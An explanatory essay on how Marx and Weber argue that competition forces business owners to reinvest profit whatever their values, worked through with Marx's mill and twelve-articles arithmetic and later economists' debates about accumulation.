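# Marx and Weber on how competition forces owners to accumulate, whatever they value

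## What do Marx and Weber claim about owners and competition?

Karl Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that competition forces every business owner, kind or greedy, to keep reinvesting and expanding. Max Weber argued in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) that a religious ethic of work helped create modern capitalism, and that once the system was established, people had to follow its rules even if they no longer held that ethic.

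Suppose a mill owner wants to send her spinners home after ten hours instead of twelve, or spend the year's profit on a house, or give it to a hospital. No law stops her, but the outcome depends on a nearby mill that sells the same yarn to the same buyers and whose owner puts the profit into more spindles and spinners. In Marx's example of such a mill, the owner spends £8,000 on cotton and machinery and £2,000 on wages, and sells the yarn for £12,000. If she spends the £2,000 profit outside the business every year, her capital stays at £10,000. If her competitor starts with the same capital and reinvests all the profit at the same rate of return, the competitor has about £62,000 after ten years.

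Marx and Weber claim that an owner who holds back will eventually either lose her business or drop her plans in order to keep it. A gap in size alone would not force this choice on her, since a small mill can stay in business beside a large one as long as both can sell at the going price.

In a chapter on what owners do with their profit, Marx writes that the sum a given business needs keeps rising as capitalist production develops. Competition imposes this need on each owner as "external coercive laws". The owner has to keep extending his capital "in order to preserve it", and can extend it only by reinvesting. He has to keep up because bigger and better-equipped mills have lower costs and can undersell the rest. In an earlier chapter, on the working day, Marx applies the same idea to hours. Overwork ruins workers' health, but taken as a whole, this does not "depend on the good or ill will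 of the individual capitalist".

Weber's book began as two journal articles in 1904 and 1905, and he revised it for a collection published in 1920. He describes the economy of his day as an immense cosmos into which people are born and which no individual can change. Anyone who trades in its markets has to follow its rules. A manufacturer who defies them for long is driven out of business as surely as a worker who will not adapt ends up on the street. The passage is short, almost an aside in a book mostly about the religious origins of the attitude that suits such an economy. Weber mentions compulsion to make clear that he does not think the capitalism of his day needs believers. He returns to it in the closing pages, with the image that Talcott Parsons translated as the "iron cage".

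### What the terms mean

Marx uses *capital* to mean money that someone uses to make more money, rather than wealth in general. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes has what he wanted once he has the clothes. A merchant who buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110 never reaches a point where he has enough, because his aim is a larger sum and he has just as much reason to trade with the £110 as he had with the £100.

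Capital in Marx's sense also involves a relation between an owner and a wage worker. *Wage labour* requires workers who are free in two senses, as Marx puts it with some irony. They are free to sell their capacity to work, a day or a week at a time, and free of anything else to sell. A spinner who owns no spindle or cotton can sell only her working day, whereas a shoemaker with his own leather and tools can sell boots.

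*Surplus value* is the value that workers add beyond what they are paid, and Marx thinks profit comes from it. In his example, a worker's food, fuel and other daily necessities take six hours of labour to produce and cost three shillings, so a day's wage is three shillings. But the worker can work for twelve hours, adding six shillings to the value of the cotton, and the owner keeps the three shillings left after the wage. Under the mill owner's ten-hour day, each worker would add only five shillings for the same wage, so the surplus would fall by a third. This calculation depends on Marx's theory that only labour creates new value. A reader can reject that theory and still follow the argument about competition, which requires only that the owner and his rivals make a profit.

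*Accumulation* means turning that profit back into capital. The mill owner accumulates if she spends £1,600 of her £2,000 on more cotton and machinery and £400 on more spinners, but not if she buys the house. Marx says that the owner alone divides the money between the two uses, and he calls the division a "deliberate act". So his claim must be that owners have a choice but do not control what follows from it.

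Capitalism had to overcome an attitude that Weber calls *traditionalism*, which is working and earning only as much as one's customary way of life needs. He illustrates it with a farm worker who mows two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. The employer wants the harvest in quickly and raises the rate to one and a quarter marks. The man could now earn three and three-quarter marks by mowing three acres, but he mows only two and earns his usual two and a half marks. Weber thinks people do not "by nature" want to earn more and more, and that they behave like this worker unless something has taught them otherwise.

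A *calling* is work understood as a duty, originally one set by God. Someone with a calling works hard even when the pay makes no difference, because slack work would be a failing. Weber's example is young women in German industry. Employers complained that most of them would not give up inherited methods of work even for higher piece rates, but made an exception for those from homes that followed Pietism, a strict and devout branch of German Protestantism. The Pietist women concentrated, kept careful account of what they could earn and felt an obligation to the job. Weber says statistical investigation confirms the pattern, but he gives no figures alongside the remark.

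Weber calls the same sense of duty, when applied to making money, the *spirit of capitalism*. His example is the advice that Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, gave to young tradesmen. Franklin told them that time is money, that credit is money, and that whoever wastes five shillings' worth of time might as well throw five shillings into the sea. Weber contrasts this with a remark by Jakob Fugger, the sixteenth-century banker. When a retired colleague urged Fugger to retire too and let others have a chance, he answered that "he wanted to make money as long as he could". Fugger was at least as keen on money as Franklin, but he was stating a personal preference, whereas Franklin was laying down a rule that he thought people had a duty to follow.

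### Three ways in which an owner's values can lose

A *costly aim* is anything that an owner wants from a business and that lowers its profit. The shorter day, the house and the hospital are costly aims. Marx and Weber both say that such aims tend to lose out under competition, but they don't distinguish between several processes that can occur separately.

Owners may keep their values but act against them to stay in business, which is *pressure on conduct*. *Capital* contains a good example, although it concerns workers. After the Ten Hours' Act of 1847 limited the hours of women and young people in British textile mills, some mill owners kept the adult men at work for twelve to fifteen hours and cited this as proof of what the men wanted. According to Marx, when the factory inspector Leonard Horner asked the men, most said that they would much rather work ten hours for less pay, but that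 if they refused the longer day others would take their places at once. They worked the longer day without coming to prefer it. Owners could find themselves in a similar position. When an earlier act, of 1833, restricted the labour of children and adolescents, some of the manufacturers who obeyed it flooded Parliament with complaints about competitors who did not. Their complaints suggest that keeping to the shorter hours cost money as long as rivals could avoid it, though they do not prove that these manufacturers cared about the children.

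In *displacement*, owners who pursue costly aims fail or lose their share of the trade, and people with other aims take over, so nobody has to act against his values. Weber tells a story of this kind about merchants who bought cloth from peasants who wove it at home. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, these merchants worked five or six hours a day, earned a respectable living, got on fairly well with their competitors and spent a good part of the day in the tavern. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went out into the country to choose his weavers and began supervising them closely. He called on customers in person, cut prices to sell more, and reinvested the profit in the business. Merchants who would not do the same had to close, though Weber adds that some who kept to the old ways survived but had to live on less.

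Weber's story is persuasive, but it is thin evidence. He asks readers to imagine the merchants' routine, and he says he knows of several such cases but names none. He describes how displacement would work but doesn't show how often it happens. The easygoing merchants already had capital, sound bookkeeping, profits and competitors, and for a long time none of this forced them to do anything. The pressure began when one of them started to compete in earnest, so owning capital in a market was evidently not enough to produce it.

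Life inside the system may also change what people want, an effect called *formation*. A mill owner who reinvests for twenty years because she must may find that she no longer wants the house. Weber makes this claim too. Capitalism, he writes, "educates and selects" the people it needs, so it changes people as well as choosing among them. He imagines asking the successful business people of his day why they are never satisfied with what they have. Some would mention their children and grandchildren, but he thinks the more accurate answer would be that business, with its continuous work, has become a necessary part of their lives.

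Marx's view on whether competition shapes what owners want is harder to pin down. He writes in the chapter on the cotton merchant that the growth of value becomes the owner's "subjective aim", and that the passion for wealth, a personal quirk in a miser, is in the capitalist "the effect of the social mechanism". Both sound like claims about psychology. But he also says that someone functions as a capitalist only in so far as getting richer is the sole motive of what he does, which is a definition. Similarly, he says in the preface that he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". Defining a role does not tell us how it changes the person who fills it. And when Marx describes actual manufacturers, he finds them divided. In his chapter on accumulation, the later, richer capitalist smiles at the old-fashioned miser, enjoys his money, and feels torn between spending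 it and making more, so competition has not wholly remade him.

Marx and Weber both plainly assert that competition puts pressure on how owners act. Weber says explicitly that owners who don't conform are displaced, while Marx implies it when he says that capital must grow if its owner is to keep it. Weber also firmly claims that capitalism shapes the owners themselves. In Marx, this idea is something between a claim and a definition.

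The differences would matter most if the pressure stopped. Suppose a law imposed the ten-hour day on every mill at once and inspectors enforced it. An owner who had run longer hours only because of competition would adopt the shorter day with relief. An owner whose values the trade had shaped would see the law as a nuisance and look for loopholes. Owners whom harsher competitors had already driven out of business would not be there to benefit.

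### Greed and compulsion

In his preface, Marx says that he does not paint capitalists and landlords in rosy colours, but that he holds individuals less responsible than any other writer would for the relations that have made them what they are. Readers often mistake his argument for the claim that capitalists are greedy. His language encourages this, since he writes of a "boundless greed after riches" that capitalist and miser share, and of sordid avarice behind the manufacturer's displays of luxury.

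Marx can accept that many mill owners are greedy, but he argues that competition, not greed, explains the long hours. If greed were the cause, replacing the greedy owners with generous ones would shorten the hours. Marx expects that within a few years the generous owners would instead be running twelve-hour days or trying to sell their mills.

The argument doesn't depend on greed being new, either. Weber says the hunger for gold is "as old as the history of man". He finds as much of it in Chinese mandarins, Roman aristocrats and modern peasants as in any capitalist, and rates the cab drivers of Naples as greedier, and certainly less scrupulous, than Englishmen in similar work. The claim about cab drivers is a national stereotype, which Weber supports only by saying that anyone can go and see for himself. He thinks unscrupulous money-making was most common in countries where capitalism had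 developed least, because a modern business needs conscientious workers and customers who can trust the firm. In his view, the new idea in the modern West was that steady, methodical money-making is a duty.

Marx also thinks that the wish for unlimited wealth predates modern times. In a footnote to his chapter on the cotton merchant, he credits Aristotle with the distinction between acquiring what a household needs, which has a limit, and making money through trade, which has none. Marx sees the market for labour as the new development. Trade and money are ancient and need only a modest level of commerce, but he argues that capital in his full sense appears only once owners of tools and materials can hire people who have nothing to sell except their work.

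## How does competition force a capitalist to accumulate, according to Marx?

Hiring workers lets an owner make a profit, but this does not explain why she has to reinvest it. Marx explains that through prices. In chapter 12 of *Capital*, he imagines that one capitalist finds a cheaper way to make the same product as the rest of his trade, and works out how this changes the capitalist's profit. The figures are for one worker on one day, in old British money, with twelve pence (12d) to the shilling (1s) and twenty shillings to the pound.

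### Twelve articles a day

The worker makes 12 articles in a twelve-hour day. Materials cost 6d for each article, or 6s for the day, and the wage is 5s, so the capitalist pays out 11s. He sells the articles at 1s each, for a total of 12s, and makes a profit of 1s.

Then one capitalist gets 24 articles out of the same twelve hours. He pays 12s for materials and the same 5s wage, 17s in all, and his cost per article drops from 11d to 8½d. He would keep the whole saving if he could sell all 24 at 1s, but Marx thinks he will find buyers for twice as many articles only by charging less. At 10d each he takes 20s and makes 3s, three times his old profit.

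A rival who sells the same article to the same buyers must also cut his price to 10d. His 12 articles then bring in 10s, but they cost him 11s to make. Without changing how he produces, he has gone from making a shilling a day on each worker to losing one.

Marx expects the rivals to adopt the new method and the innovator's extra profit to disappear once they all have it. The price is then 9d, which Marx reckons is the article's value when everyone makes it the new way. Each adopter takes in 18s a day and makes 1s profit, the same profit as at the start, but he now has to spend 17s a day to earn it instead of 11s. A firm that has not adopted the method takes in 9s a day and loses 2s.

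| | Price | Articles | Sales | Outlay | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, old method | 1s | 12 | 12s | 11s | +1s |
| Innovator | 10d | 24 | 20s | 17s | +3s |
| Rival, old method | 10d | 12 | 10s | 11s | −1s |
| Adopters, once the method is general | 9d | 24 | 18s | 17s | +1s |
| Firm that has not adopted | 9d | 12 | 9s | 11s | −2s |

Marx works out the first two rows himself, and the other three follow from his figures. The wage stays at 5s in every row. Marx lets it change later in the chapter, because his main purpose is to explain how capitalists as a class gain from cheaper goods. If the cheaper articles include the food and shirts workers live on, wages can fall too. He supposes a fall from 5s to 3s, which would add 2s to the profit on each worker's day. But he says that a capitalist who cheapens shirts wants to undersell other shirt makers, and need not be aiming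 at lower wages.

One ambitious owner is enough to start the process, as in Weber's story about the cloth merchants. The others then have to respond, whatever they care about. A rival loses a shilling a day per worker whether he would rather go on as before or is greedy but slow to respond.

The example exaggerates how fast this happens. If a trade has a hundred equal producers and one of them doubles his output, the total supply rises by only one per cent, and he could probably sell everything at a price just below 1s. with little effect on his rivals. Marx had described a more gradual start in *Wage Labour and Capital*, a series of newspaper articles from 1849. In it, a linen maker weaves a whole yard in the time his competitors need for half a yard, and charges only a small percentage less than they do. Serious losses come later, as more producers copy him and their extra output pushes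 the price down for everyone.

### From a cheaper method to a larger business

So far the rivals have had to change how they produce. Marx also claims that they have to keep enlarging their capital. The two are connected because the new method of production raises their outlay from 11s to 17s.

Suppose the mill owner employs a hundred workers on these terms. She pays out £55 a day under the old method and £85 under the new one. She has to pay for materials and wages before her customers pay her. If the gap is sixty working days, she needs £3,300 to keep the old method going and £5,100 for the new one. The extra £1,800, all of it for materials, is more than a year's profit, since £5 a day over 300 working days comes to £1,500. Marx leaves machines out of the example, and any she has to buy will add to the sum.

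If she waits to invest until the price has fallen to 10d, she will be losing £5 a day and have no profit to invest, so she will need savings or a loan. A careful owner will therefore build up her capital before any rival moves. This is one sense in which she has to extend her capital "in order to preserve it", as Marx puts it in chapter 24, *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*.

Marx gives another reason in a later volume, which his collaborator Friedrich Engels put together from his drafts and published in 1894. When better methods arrive, owners' existing equipment loses value even if it works as well as it ever did, so an owner who adds nothing to her mill gets poorer. Marx, in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, says that owners have to improve production and expand its scale just to protect themselves, "under penalty of ruin".

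However, Marx's example does not rule out that the mill owner could adopt the new method and keep only fifty workers. They would make the same 1,200 articles a day that a hundred made before, and she would pay out £42 10s, less than she used to. At 9d an article she would take in £45 and make a profit of £2 10s, half of what she made before. She would still be in business, with a smaller capital than she started with.

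The arithmetic of chapter 12 shows only that the owner must adopt the method. To show that she must also grow, Marx has to assume either that a large business can make each article more cheaply than a small one, or that the new equipment is too big and expensive for a small business to use. He believes both. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he says that once the costlier equipment is in general use in a trade, smaller capitals can no longer enter it. In the 1849 articles, each new generation of machines costs more than the last, so the owner has to sell far more goods just to cover their cost. Marx writes there that all the owner has gained is "the obligation to furnish a greater product" in the same working time. Then a rival installs even better machines, and the owner has to respond again.

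The compulsion to grow is therefore only as strong as the cost advantage of being large. In a trade where a workshop of five can match a factory's cost per article, the workshop's owner has to keep her methods up to date but can stay small.

### The capitalist and the miser

In Marx's view, a miser shares the capitalist's passion for wealth but hoards his money instead of using it to buy cotton or hire spinners. The hoard earns nothing, so he grows richer only by working hard and going without. A capitalist, according to *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital*, grows richer at the rate he can get work out of other people. A miser can also stop hoarding whenever he likes because, unlike a capitalist, he has no competitors to undersell him.

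In the same chapter Marx calls the capitalist "personified capital", meaning the role and not the person who fills it. In that role, anything an owner spends on herself is a "robbery" of accumulation. Marx compares this to double-entry bookkeeping, which records an owner's private spending as a debit against her capital. A bookkeeper makes the same entry whether the owner took out £500 for a carriage or for a hospital, and the entry does not limit what she may take out next year. Marx also credits the capitalist with creating the material basis for a better society, in which everyone could develop fully and freely, by driving people to produce for the sake of producing.

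### Why large capitals beat small ones

In chapter 25, *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, Marx distinguishes two ways a business can become large. The first is *concentration*, the growth of a capital through reinvestment, as when the mill owner buys more spindles out of each year's profit. Concentration is slow, because all the capitals in a country together can grow only as fast as its wealth does. It is also repeatedly undone as new firms split off from old ones and families divide their property. If an owner leaves a £10,000 business to four children who go their separate ways, each starts again with £2,500.

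*Centralisation* means that existing capitals come under fewer owners, when one firm takes over or ruins another or when several merge. It requires no new wealth and can happen very quickly. Marx says it could, in principle, continue until a single capitalist or company owned all the capital.

Marx expects this because firms compete by making their goods cheaper, cheapness depends on how productive the workers are, and productivity depends on the scale of production. He concludes that "the larger capitals beat the smaller." The advantages of scale, for him, come from dividing up the work and sharing big machines. A steam engine that costs £300 a year to run adds £3 to the yearly cost of each loom in a mill with a hundred looms, but only £1 in a mill with three hundred. Marx admits that he offers only a brief hint at a few facts. He also adds "caeteris paribus", other things being equal, and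 often they are not. A large firm may have worse managers, or its customers may live too far away.

*Capital Vol. III Part III* also argues that a large capital can grow by more each year even when it earns a lower rate of profit. A capital of 1,000 that earns 10 per cent has 100 to invest, while a capital of 100 that earns 20 per cent has only 20. But the smaller capital is growing twice as fast in proportion to its size, and if both kept their rates and reinvested all their profit, it would overtake the larger one in less than thirty years. The large owner's real advantage is being able to pay for an expensive machine this year, which is decisive only if the small owner's higher rate of profit will fall before he can afford one too.

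Marx says that many small firms fail but new ones keep forming. In his account, small capitals crowd into trades that large-scale industry has not yet fully taken over, and competition there is fiercest because the competitors are so many and so small. When firms fail, part of their capital passes to the winners and the rest vanishes. In the later volume he says that centralisation would soon bring the whole system down if other tendencies did not keep breaking capital up again.

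Credit speeds up the process. In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, Marx describes credit as beginning as a "humble assistant" of accumulation, as lenders collect small sums from across society and pass them to capitalists, and then becoming a terrible weapon in the competitive struggle. For the mill owner who needs £1,800 quickly, a loan can replace more than a year's saving. But her rivals can borrow too, and Marx thinks the money tends to flow to the large ones. People with too little capital to start their own business lend it to the managers of big enterprises. He says much less about the small firm with a good idea that grows large by borrowing, although credit makes that possible too.

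Joint-stock companies can raise capital faster than one owner can save it, because they sell shares to many investors. Marx says the world would still have no railways if it had waited for a few individuals to grow rich enough to build one, but that companies managed it "in the twinkling of an eye". Saving may therefore not protect an owner. The mill owner might reinvest every penny for twenty years and then face a new company that raised a larger sum in a month. She can then sell out or join it, and either way her capital survives but she no longer controls it.

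Centralisation might also reduce the pressure that produced it, since the only firm left in a trade has no rivals to undersell. Marx doesn't follow this up in chapter 25, but in *Capital Vol. III Part III* he says that if a few big established capitals took over all the formation of new capital, the "vital flame of production" would go out. Their total profit would be large enough to make up for a low rate of profit, whereas newcomers have to compete for a place in the market.

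### Does the argument need the labour theory of value?

Marx explains the example of the twelve articles in terms of labour. A day's work adds 6s of value, which comes to 6d per article if the day produces 12 articles and 3d if it produces 24. Each article also uses 6d of materials, so the innovator's article is worth only 9d, while the ordinary article is still worth 1s because that is the labour the trade as a whole needs to make it. According to Marx, the law that labour-time determines value, "acting as a coercive law of competition", forces the other capitalists to adopt the new method.

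But the same result follows from costs and prices alone, without a theory of value. The old method costs 11d an article and the new one 8½d. At any price between these two, the innovator makes money and producers using the old method lose it. In a footnote, Marx quotes a version of this argument from a 1720 pamphlet in favour of the East India trade. If my neighbour can sell cheap because he needs little labour, its author writes, "I must contrive to sell as cheap as he".

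The labour theory does affect the final price. Before the innovation, capitalists in the trade made 1s on an outlay of 11s, a return of about 9 per cent. At 9d they make 1s on 17s, which is less than 6 per cent. If other trades still pay 9 per cent, some will move their money there, and the price will recover to about 9¼d, where the return is 9 per cent again. Adopters then make a little over 1s 6d per worker per day, and a firm with the old method still loses money, though about 1s 9d instead of 2s. Marx knew about this effect, and in his third volume he drops the assumption that goods sell at their labour values and instead adds an average rate of profit to their cost.

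In one example in *Capital Vol. III Part III*, saving labour matters to a capitalist only when it lowers his costs. An article costs him 20s to make: ½s for wear on machinery, 17½s for materials and 2s for wages. A new machine would halve the labour but triple the wear, so he would spend 1½s on machinery, 17½s on materials and 1s on wages. The article would contain less labour but still cost 20s, so he has no reason to buy the machine. Engels put this passage in brackets and noted that it goes somewhat beyond what he had found in Marx's manuscript, so it may be partly Engels's own.

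Lyu (2025), in *Fixed Capital, the Cost Criterion, and the Falling Rate of Profit*, traces the distinction between methods that save labour and methods that save money through the work of the economist Nobuo Okishio. In 1961 Okishio pointed out that capitalists choose methods that save money. He then proved that if they adopt a cheaper method while the real wage stays the same, the general rate of profit must rise. This challenges Marx's view that competition could drive owners to adopt methods that leave them all with a lower rate of profit. If Okishio is right, the owners who survive the competition to cut costs at least earn a higher rate of profit.

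Lyu argues that the proof fails once machines last for more than one period, if owners count wages, materials and depreciation as costs but not the profit they could have made by investing the money elsewhere. Suppose a new machine saves an amount S in wages each year, a fraction δ of its price wears away each year, and the current rate of profit is r. These owners will buy it as long as the extra machinery costs less than S/δ, but the general rate of profit rises only if it costs less than (1 + r)S/(r + δ), a smaller sum. With £100 saved in wages, 10 per cent depreciation and a 10 per cent rate of profit, the limits are £1,000 and £550. A machine that costs £800 therefore cuts an owner's costs by £20 a year, but lowers the general rate of profit once everyone has one.

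The weak point is the owner's decision. She would spend £800 on a machine to gain £20 a year, a return of under 3 per cent, when money elsewhere earns 10. Left to herself, she would surely not buy it. The economist Anwar Shaikh replies that competition forces capitalists to take the method with the higher profit margin, even if it lowers their rate of profit, presumably because a firm with lower running costs can win a price war. Michl compares this with the more usual view that capitalists adopt a method only if it raises their own rate of profit, at least for a time. Marx seems closer to the usual view. He says that no capitalist ever voluntarily introduces a method that reduces his rate of profit. The innovator profits at first, and the rate of profit falls later, when everybody has copied him.

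This dispute is about whether surviving owners end up better or worse off. The argument that competition forces owners to accumulate requires only that a firm loses money when its costs are above the going price, which is true either way.

### How much of the profit has to go back?

In the most famous line of chapter 24, "Accumulate, accumulate! That is Moses and the prophets!", Marx is mocking the classical economists, who, he says, saw the capitalist as a machine for turning profit into more capital. He doesn't mean that capitalists must reinvest everything, though the line can sound that way out of context. In his own examples, owners keep a good part of the money. In *Conversion of Surplus-Value into Capital* he supposes that a capitalist class with £3,000 of surplus value reinvests 80 per cent, or £2,400, and consumes the rest.

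*Capital Volume II*, which Engels also published after Marx's death, models an economy with two branches, one making means of production and the other consumer goods. Marx assumes that capitalists in the first branch reinvest half of their surplus value, and works out how much those in the second must reinvest for trade between the branches to balance. Over five years, total capital grows by 60 per cent and the capitalists' consumption by 34 per cent. Marx doesn't derive the reinvestment rate of one half from competition, so the model shows only that he saw no conflict between accumulation and comfort.

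Marx's account of luxury supports the same point. In the early days of Manchester's trade, profits were low, and a manufacturer could build up capital only by living like a miser. Marx takes his details from a 1795 book by a Dr Aikin. A manufacturer spent at most sixpence on punch and a penny on tobacco in an evening at the public house, and his neighbours would shake their heads if he served his guests a pint of foreign wine. Until 1758, nobody in the city saw a working businessman with his own carriage. By the end of the century, manufacturers were spending freely from the proceeds of trade across Europe.

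Marx thinks some of this spending is good for business, because a rich man's house reassures lenders and luxury so becomes one of the costs of getting credit. He also says an owner's spending can grow along with his accumulation without either necessarily restricting the other. And if competition fixed the whole division between spending and accumulation, the later capitalist would have no reason to feel what Marx calls a "Faustian conflict" between them. Around 1820, the economist Thomas Malthus proposed to resolve this conflict by having capitalists do the saving while landlords, officials and clergy did the spending. According to Marx, the capitalists protested loudly because they had long been used to living well.

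It therefore makes more sense to read Marx as saying that competition imposes a minimum. An owner has to reinvest enough to keep her costs close to those of her rivals, and she can spend the rest of the profit as she likes. The minimum depends on what the new method costs, how soon she needs it and how much she can borrow. Suppose the mill owner sees the change coming and still makes £1,500 a year. If she has three years to find the £1,800, she can set aside £600 a year and spend £900 on the house or the hospital. If she has one year, she must reinvest the entire profit and borrow another £300. In a decade when methods change little, she may not need to add any capital.

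But the minimum depends on what other owners do. If costs keep falling as firms grow, a rival who reinvests everything will soon be able to charge less, and what was enough for the mill owner last year will be too little this year. In the extreme case, every owner has to match the most frugal one in the trade, and the minimum becomes the whole profit. If the savings from size run out at, say, three hundred looms, a rival who expands beyond that doesn't lower his costs any further, and an owner with three hundred looms can spend her profit as she likes. Her share of the trade's wealth will shrink, but she won't lose money. Marx believed that the advantages of size were large and still increasing in his day, but he doesn't show that they never run out.

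Crotty and Goldstein (1992), in *The Impact of Profitability, Financial Fragility and Competitive Regime Shifts on Investment*, build a model around a minimum of this kind. A company's managers normally weigh growth against financial safety and invest as much as they see fit. They also believe that the company will not survive future attacks by rivals if the gap between foreign rivals' price and its own unit cost falls below a certain level. While the gap stays above that level, this belief does not affect how much they invest. If cheap imports push the gap below that level, they have to invest in cutting costs, often with borrowed money because their profits have also fallen. Crotty (1993), in *Rethinking Marxian Investment Theory*, calls this "coerced investment" and uses it to explain why American industry kept investing through a period of strong foreign competition.

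Crotty and Goldstein tested the theory on US manufacturing from 1954 to 1988. When imports took an extra percentage point of the American market, manufacturers' yearly investment eventually rose by about 1.65 per cent of their capital stock, with profits and debt held constant. Marx would expect a rise, and this one is large. However, a fall of one percentage point in the rate of profit reduced investment by about one point, so import competition also discouraged investment by reducing profits, and the theory doesn't predict which effect is stronger. The data cover manufacturing as a whole, so they are too broad to determine whether the companies under most pressure did the investing, or whether the money went into cutting costs. Crotty and Goldstein say the results are consistent with coercion but do not prove it.

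## Does competition create the drive to accumulate or only enforce it?

The mill owner adopts a cheaper method because a rival has adopted it and will undersell her. That threat explains her choice but not his, since nobody was underselling him when he began. If owners only reacted to each other, a trade of contented people could go on unchanged for generations, as Weber's cloth merchants nearly did. It isn't obvious that competition can explain why the first owner changes.

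Marx's wording suggests that competition passes on a drive that comes from somewhere else. In the chapter on what owners do with their profit, he writes that competition makes each capitalist feel the "immanent laws" of capitalist production as external ones. "Immanent" means built in, so the laws must already exist. Just before this, he attributes the capitalist's passion for wealth to a social mechanism "of which he is but one of the wheels", and he adds competition only afterwards, with a "moreover". But he then says that competition compels the owner to keep extending his capital, as if competition were itself a cause.

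If competition creates the pressure to accumulate, an owner with other plans for her profit can pursue them once she gets rid of her rivals. But if competition only transmits that pressure, getting rid of her rivals might change very little.

### Competition in the *Grundrisse*

Marx says more about this in the *Grundrisse*, a rough draft he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. He is arguing with Adam Smith, who thought that the rate of profit falls as a country's capital grows because more capitalists compete for business. David Ricardo had replied that competition can even out profits between trades but can't lower the average. Marx agrees with Ricardo and goes further. He writes that competition "executes the inner laws of capital" and makes them compulsory for each individual capital, "but it does not invent them".

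In *Capital Vol. III Part III*, Marx again treats accumulation as the cause of the competitive struggle. He imagines a capital of 1,000 that yields a profit of 100. It grows to 1,500, but the profit is still 100, so the original 1,000 now earns only 66⅔. While profits were good, the capitalists shared them like brothers, each in proportion to his investment. Now they have losses to share, and each tries to push his part on to someone else. This struggle drives owners to install new machines, which contributes to the next round of accumulation.

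Both passages are about the rate of profit, though. Competition could still be the reason owners reinvest their share, even if it doesn't determine how much profit there is to divide.

Other parts of the draft make it hard to separate the drive to accumulate from competition. In the fourth notebook of the *Grundrisse*, Marx calls competition "nothing other than the inner nature of capital" as it appears in the dealings of many capitals with one another, and adds that capital "can only exist as many capitals". In the sixth notebook, he writes that these capitals force capital's own requirements "upon one another and upon themselves" through competition. If capital never existed without rivals, the drive can't have come before the enforcement.

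Palermo (2017) explains in *Competition* that Marx first planned a section on "capital in general", which would ignore competition, and then a separate section on competition. By the time he wrote *Capital*, he had dropped the phrase "capital in general". He says in the first volume that he can't analyse competition yet, but he mentions it in twelve chapters. Roman Rosdolsky, a historian of Marx's drafts, concluded that Marx had found it impossible to describe capital without including its internal rivalries. The economist Fred Moseley disagrees. He thinks Marx dropped the phrase but kept the distinction, as one between society's total capital and the competition among its parts.

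### Competition as the source

The Belgian economist Ernest Mandel gives the plainest version of this reading in *The Laws of Motion of the Capitalist Mode of Production*: "Without competition, the fire of growth would burn out." His argument starts from private property in the means of production. Because separate owners hold them, there are many capitals, and the owners sell to buyers they don't know. No owner can be sure of making the average profit, or even of selling everything he produces. He protects himself by trying to get ahead of the others, which takes more capital, so he has to put part of his profit back into the business.

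Mandel says that owners seek profit by definition, because nobody goes into business to recover exactly what he put in. In his account, competition explains only why they reinvest the profit when they could consume it, and even this explanation depends on large firms having lower costs, which he takes for granted. His one illustration also doesn't fit the argument well. Charles Wilson, the head of General Motors, told a Congressional enquiry that the company used to set the expected price of its cars by adding 15 per cent to production costs. A company that can set prices this way doesn't seem to be under much threat of being undersold.

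The American historian Robert Brenner gave this reading a historical basis. In *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (1976), he asked why English farming became so much more productive than French farming in the early modern period. Many French peasants kept their land. They could feed themselves from it and sell the surplus, so they could survive a bad year at the market. Many English farmers rented from landlords who could let the farm to the highest bidder. A tenant had to sell grain to pay the rent, and a neighbour who grew grain more cheaply could outbid him when the lease ran out.

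Ellen Meiksins Wood, a political theorist, developed the idea in *The Origin of Capitalism* (1999). She argued that people had traded for thousands of years, and that for most of them the market was an opportunity they could take or leave. It became an imperative once they could get land, tools or food only by buying and selling successfully. Wood thought this dependence came before most people worked for wages and helped bring wage labour about. Marx argues nearly the reverse in *Capital*, where production for sale takes over a whole society only once wage labour is its basis.

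Brenner and Wood explain who starts accumulating better than Mandel does. The tenant farmer in their account doesn't have to want more than he has. He wants to keep the farm, other people want it too, and growing grain more cheaply is the safest way to hold on to it. But Weber's cloth merchants are a difficulty for Brenner and Wood, because the merchants depended on the market long before it put any real pressure on them.

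### Capital as the source

Other readers start from the aim of making money, which has no natural stopping point. In the sixth notebook of the *Grundrisse*, Marx copies out a description of this aim by Thomas Chalmers, a clergyman who wrote on economics. A merchant worth £20,000 this year wants to be worth £24,000 next year, even if prices have risen so much that the larger sum buys no more than the smaller one did. He needs no rival to make him want this, because he measures his success in pounds and there can always be more of them.

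Michael Heinrich, a German political scientist, thinks that endless growth is part of what capital is, and that an owner adopts this purpose insofar as he acts as a capitalist. He also says that competition forces owners to pursue growth whatever they prefer. He therefore differs from Mandel mainly over whether to explain capital's drive to grow or competition first. According to Palermo, Heinrich believes that Marx's section on "capital in general" had an impossible task, because it had to contain everything that shows up in competition at a level of abstraction that excludes competition.

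In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone traces the drive to the way a capitalist economy measures wealth. In Marx's example of the twelve articles, once everybody has the new method, a day's work produces twice as many goods but adds no more value than before. Postone compares this to a treadmill on which producers have to speed up just to stay in place. He thinks the treadmill could run without markets or private owners, for instance in an economy where the state owned the factories but still measured wealth by labour time. But it is hard to see what would make the state's managers keep up if they had no rivals to lose money to.

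Christopher Arthur, a British philosopher, argues that capital is roughly what Hegel called an "Idea", a concept that has become fully actual in the world rather than a thought in someone's head. On his account, when people exchange very different goods as amounts of money, they create a system that moves towards more money, a direction no owner gave it. Arthur also treats competition as part of capital from the start, so he doesn't think the drive to accumulate ever existed without competition.

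The Danish philosopher Søren Mau gives the fullest account of how such a system gains power over people. In *‘The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations’*, Mau (2021) defines power as the ability to make people do certain things, and distinguishes three forms of it. Violence acts on people's bodies, ideology acts on how they understand the world, and economic power changes their surroundings so that they have to act in a certain way to live. Mau calls economic power "mute compulsion", a phrase Marx used for the pressure on workers after violence had separated them from the land.

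Mau extends it to owners using a distinction he borrows from Brenner. The vertical relation is between owners and workers. A spinner has to work for somebody because she has no other way to get food. The horizontal relation is among sellers of the same thing, and it binds owners too. The mill owner has to meet the going price for yarn, much as the spinner has to accept the going wage. The owner is still better off, since the worst that can happen to her is losing the mill and having to look for a job, which the spinner already has to do.

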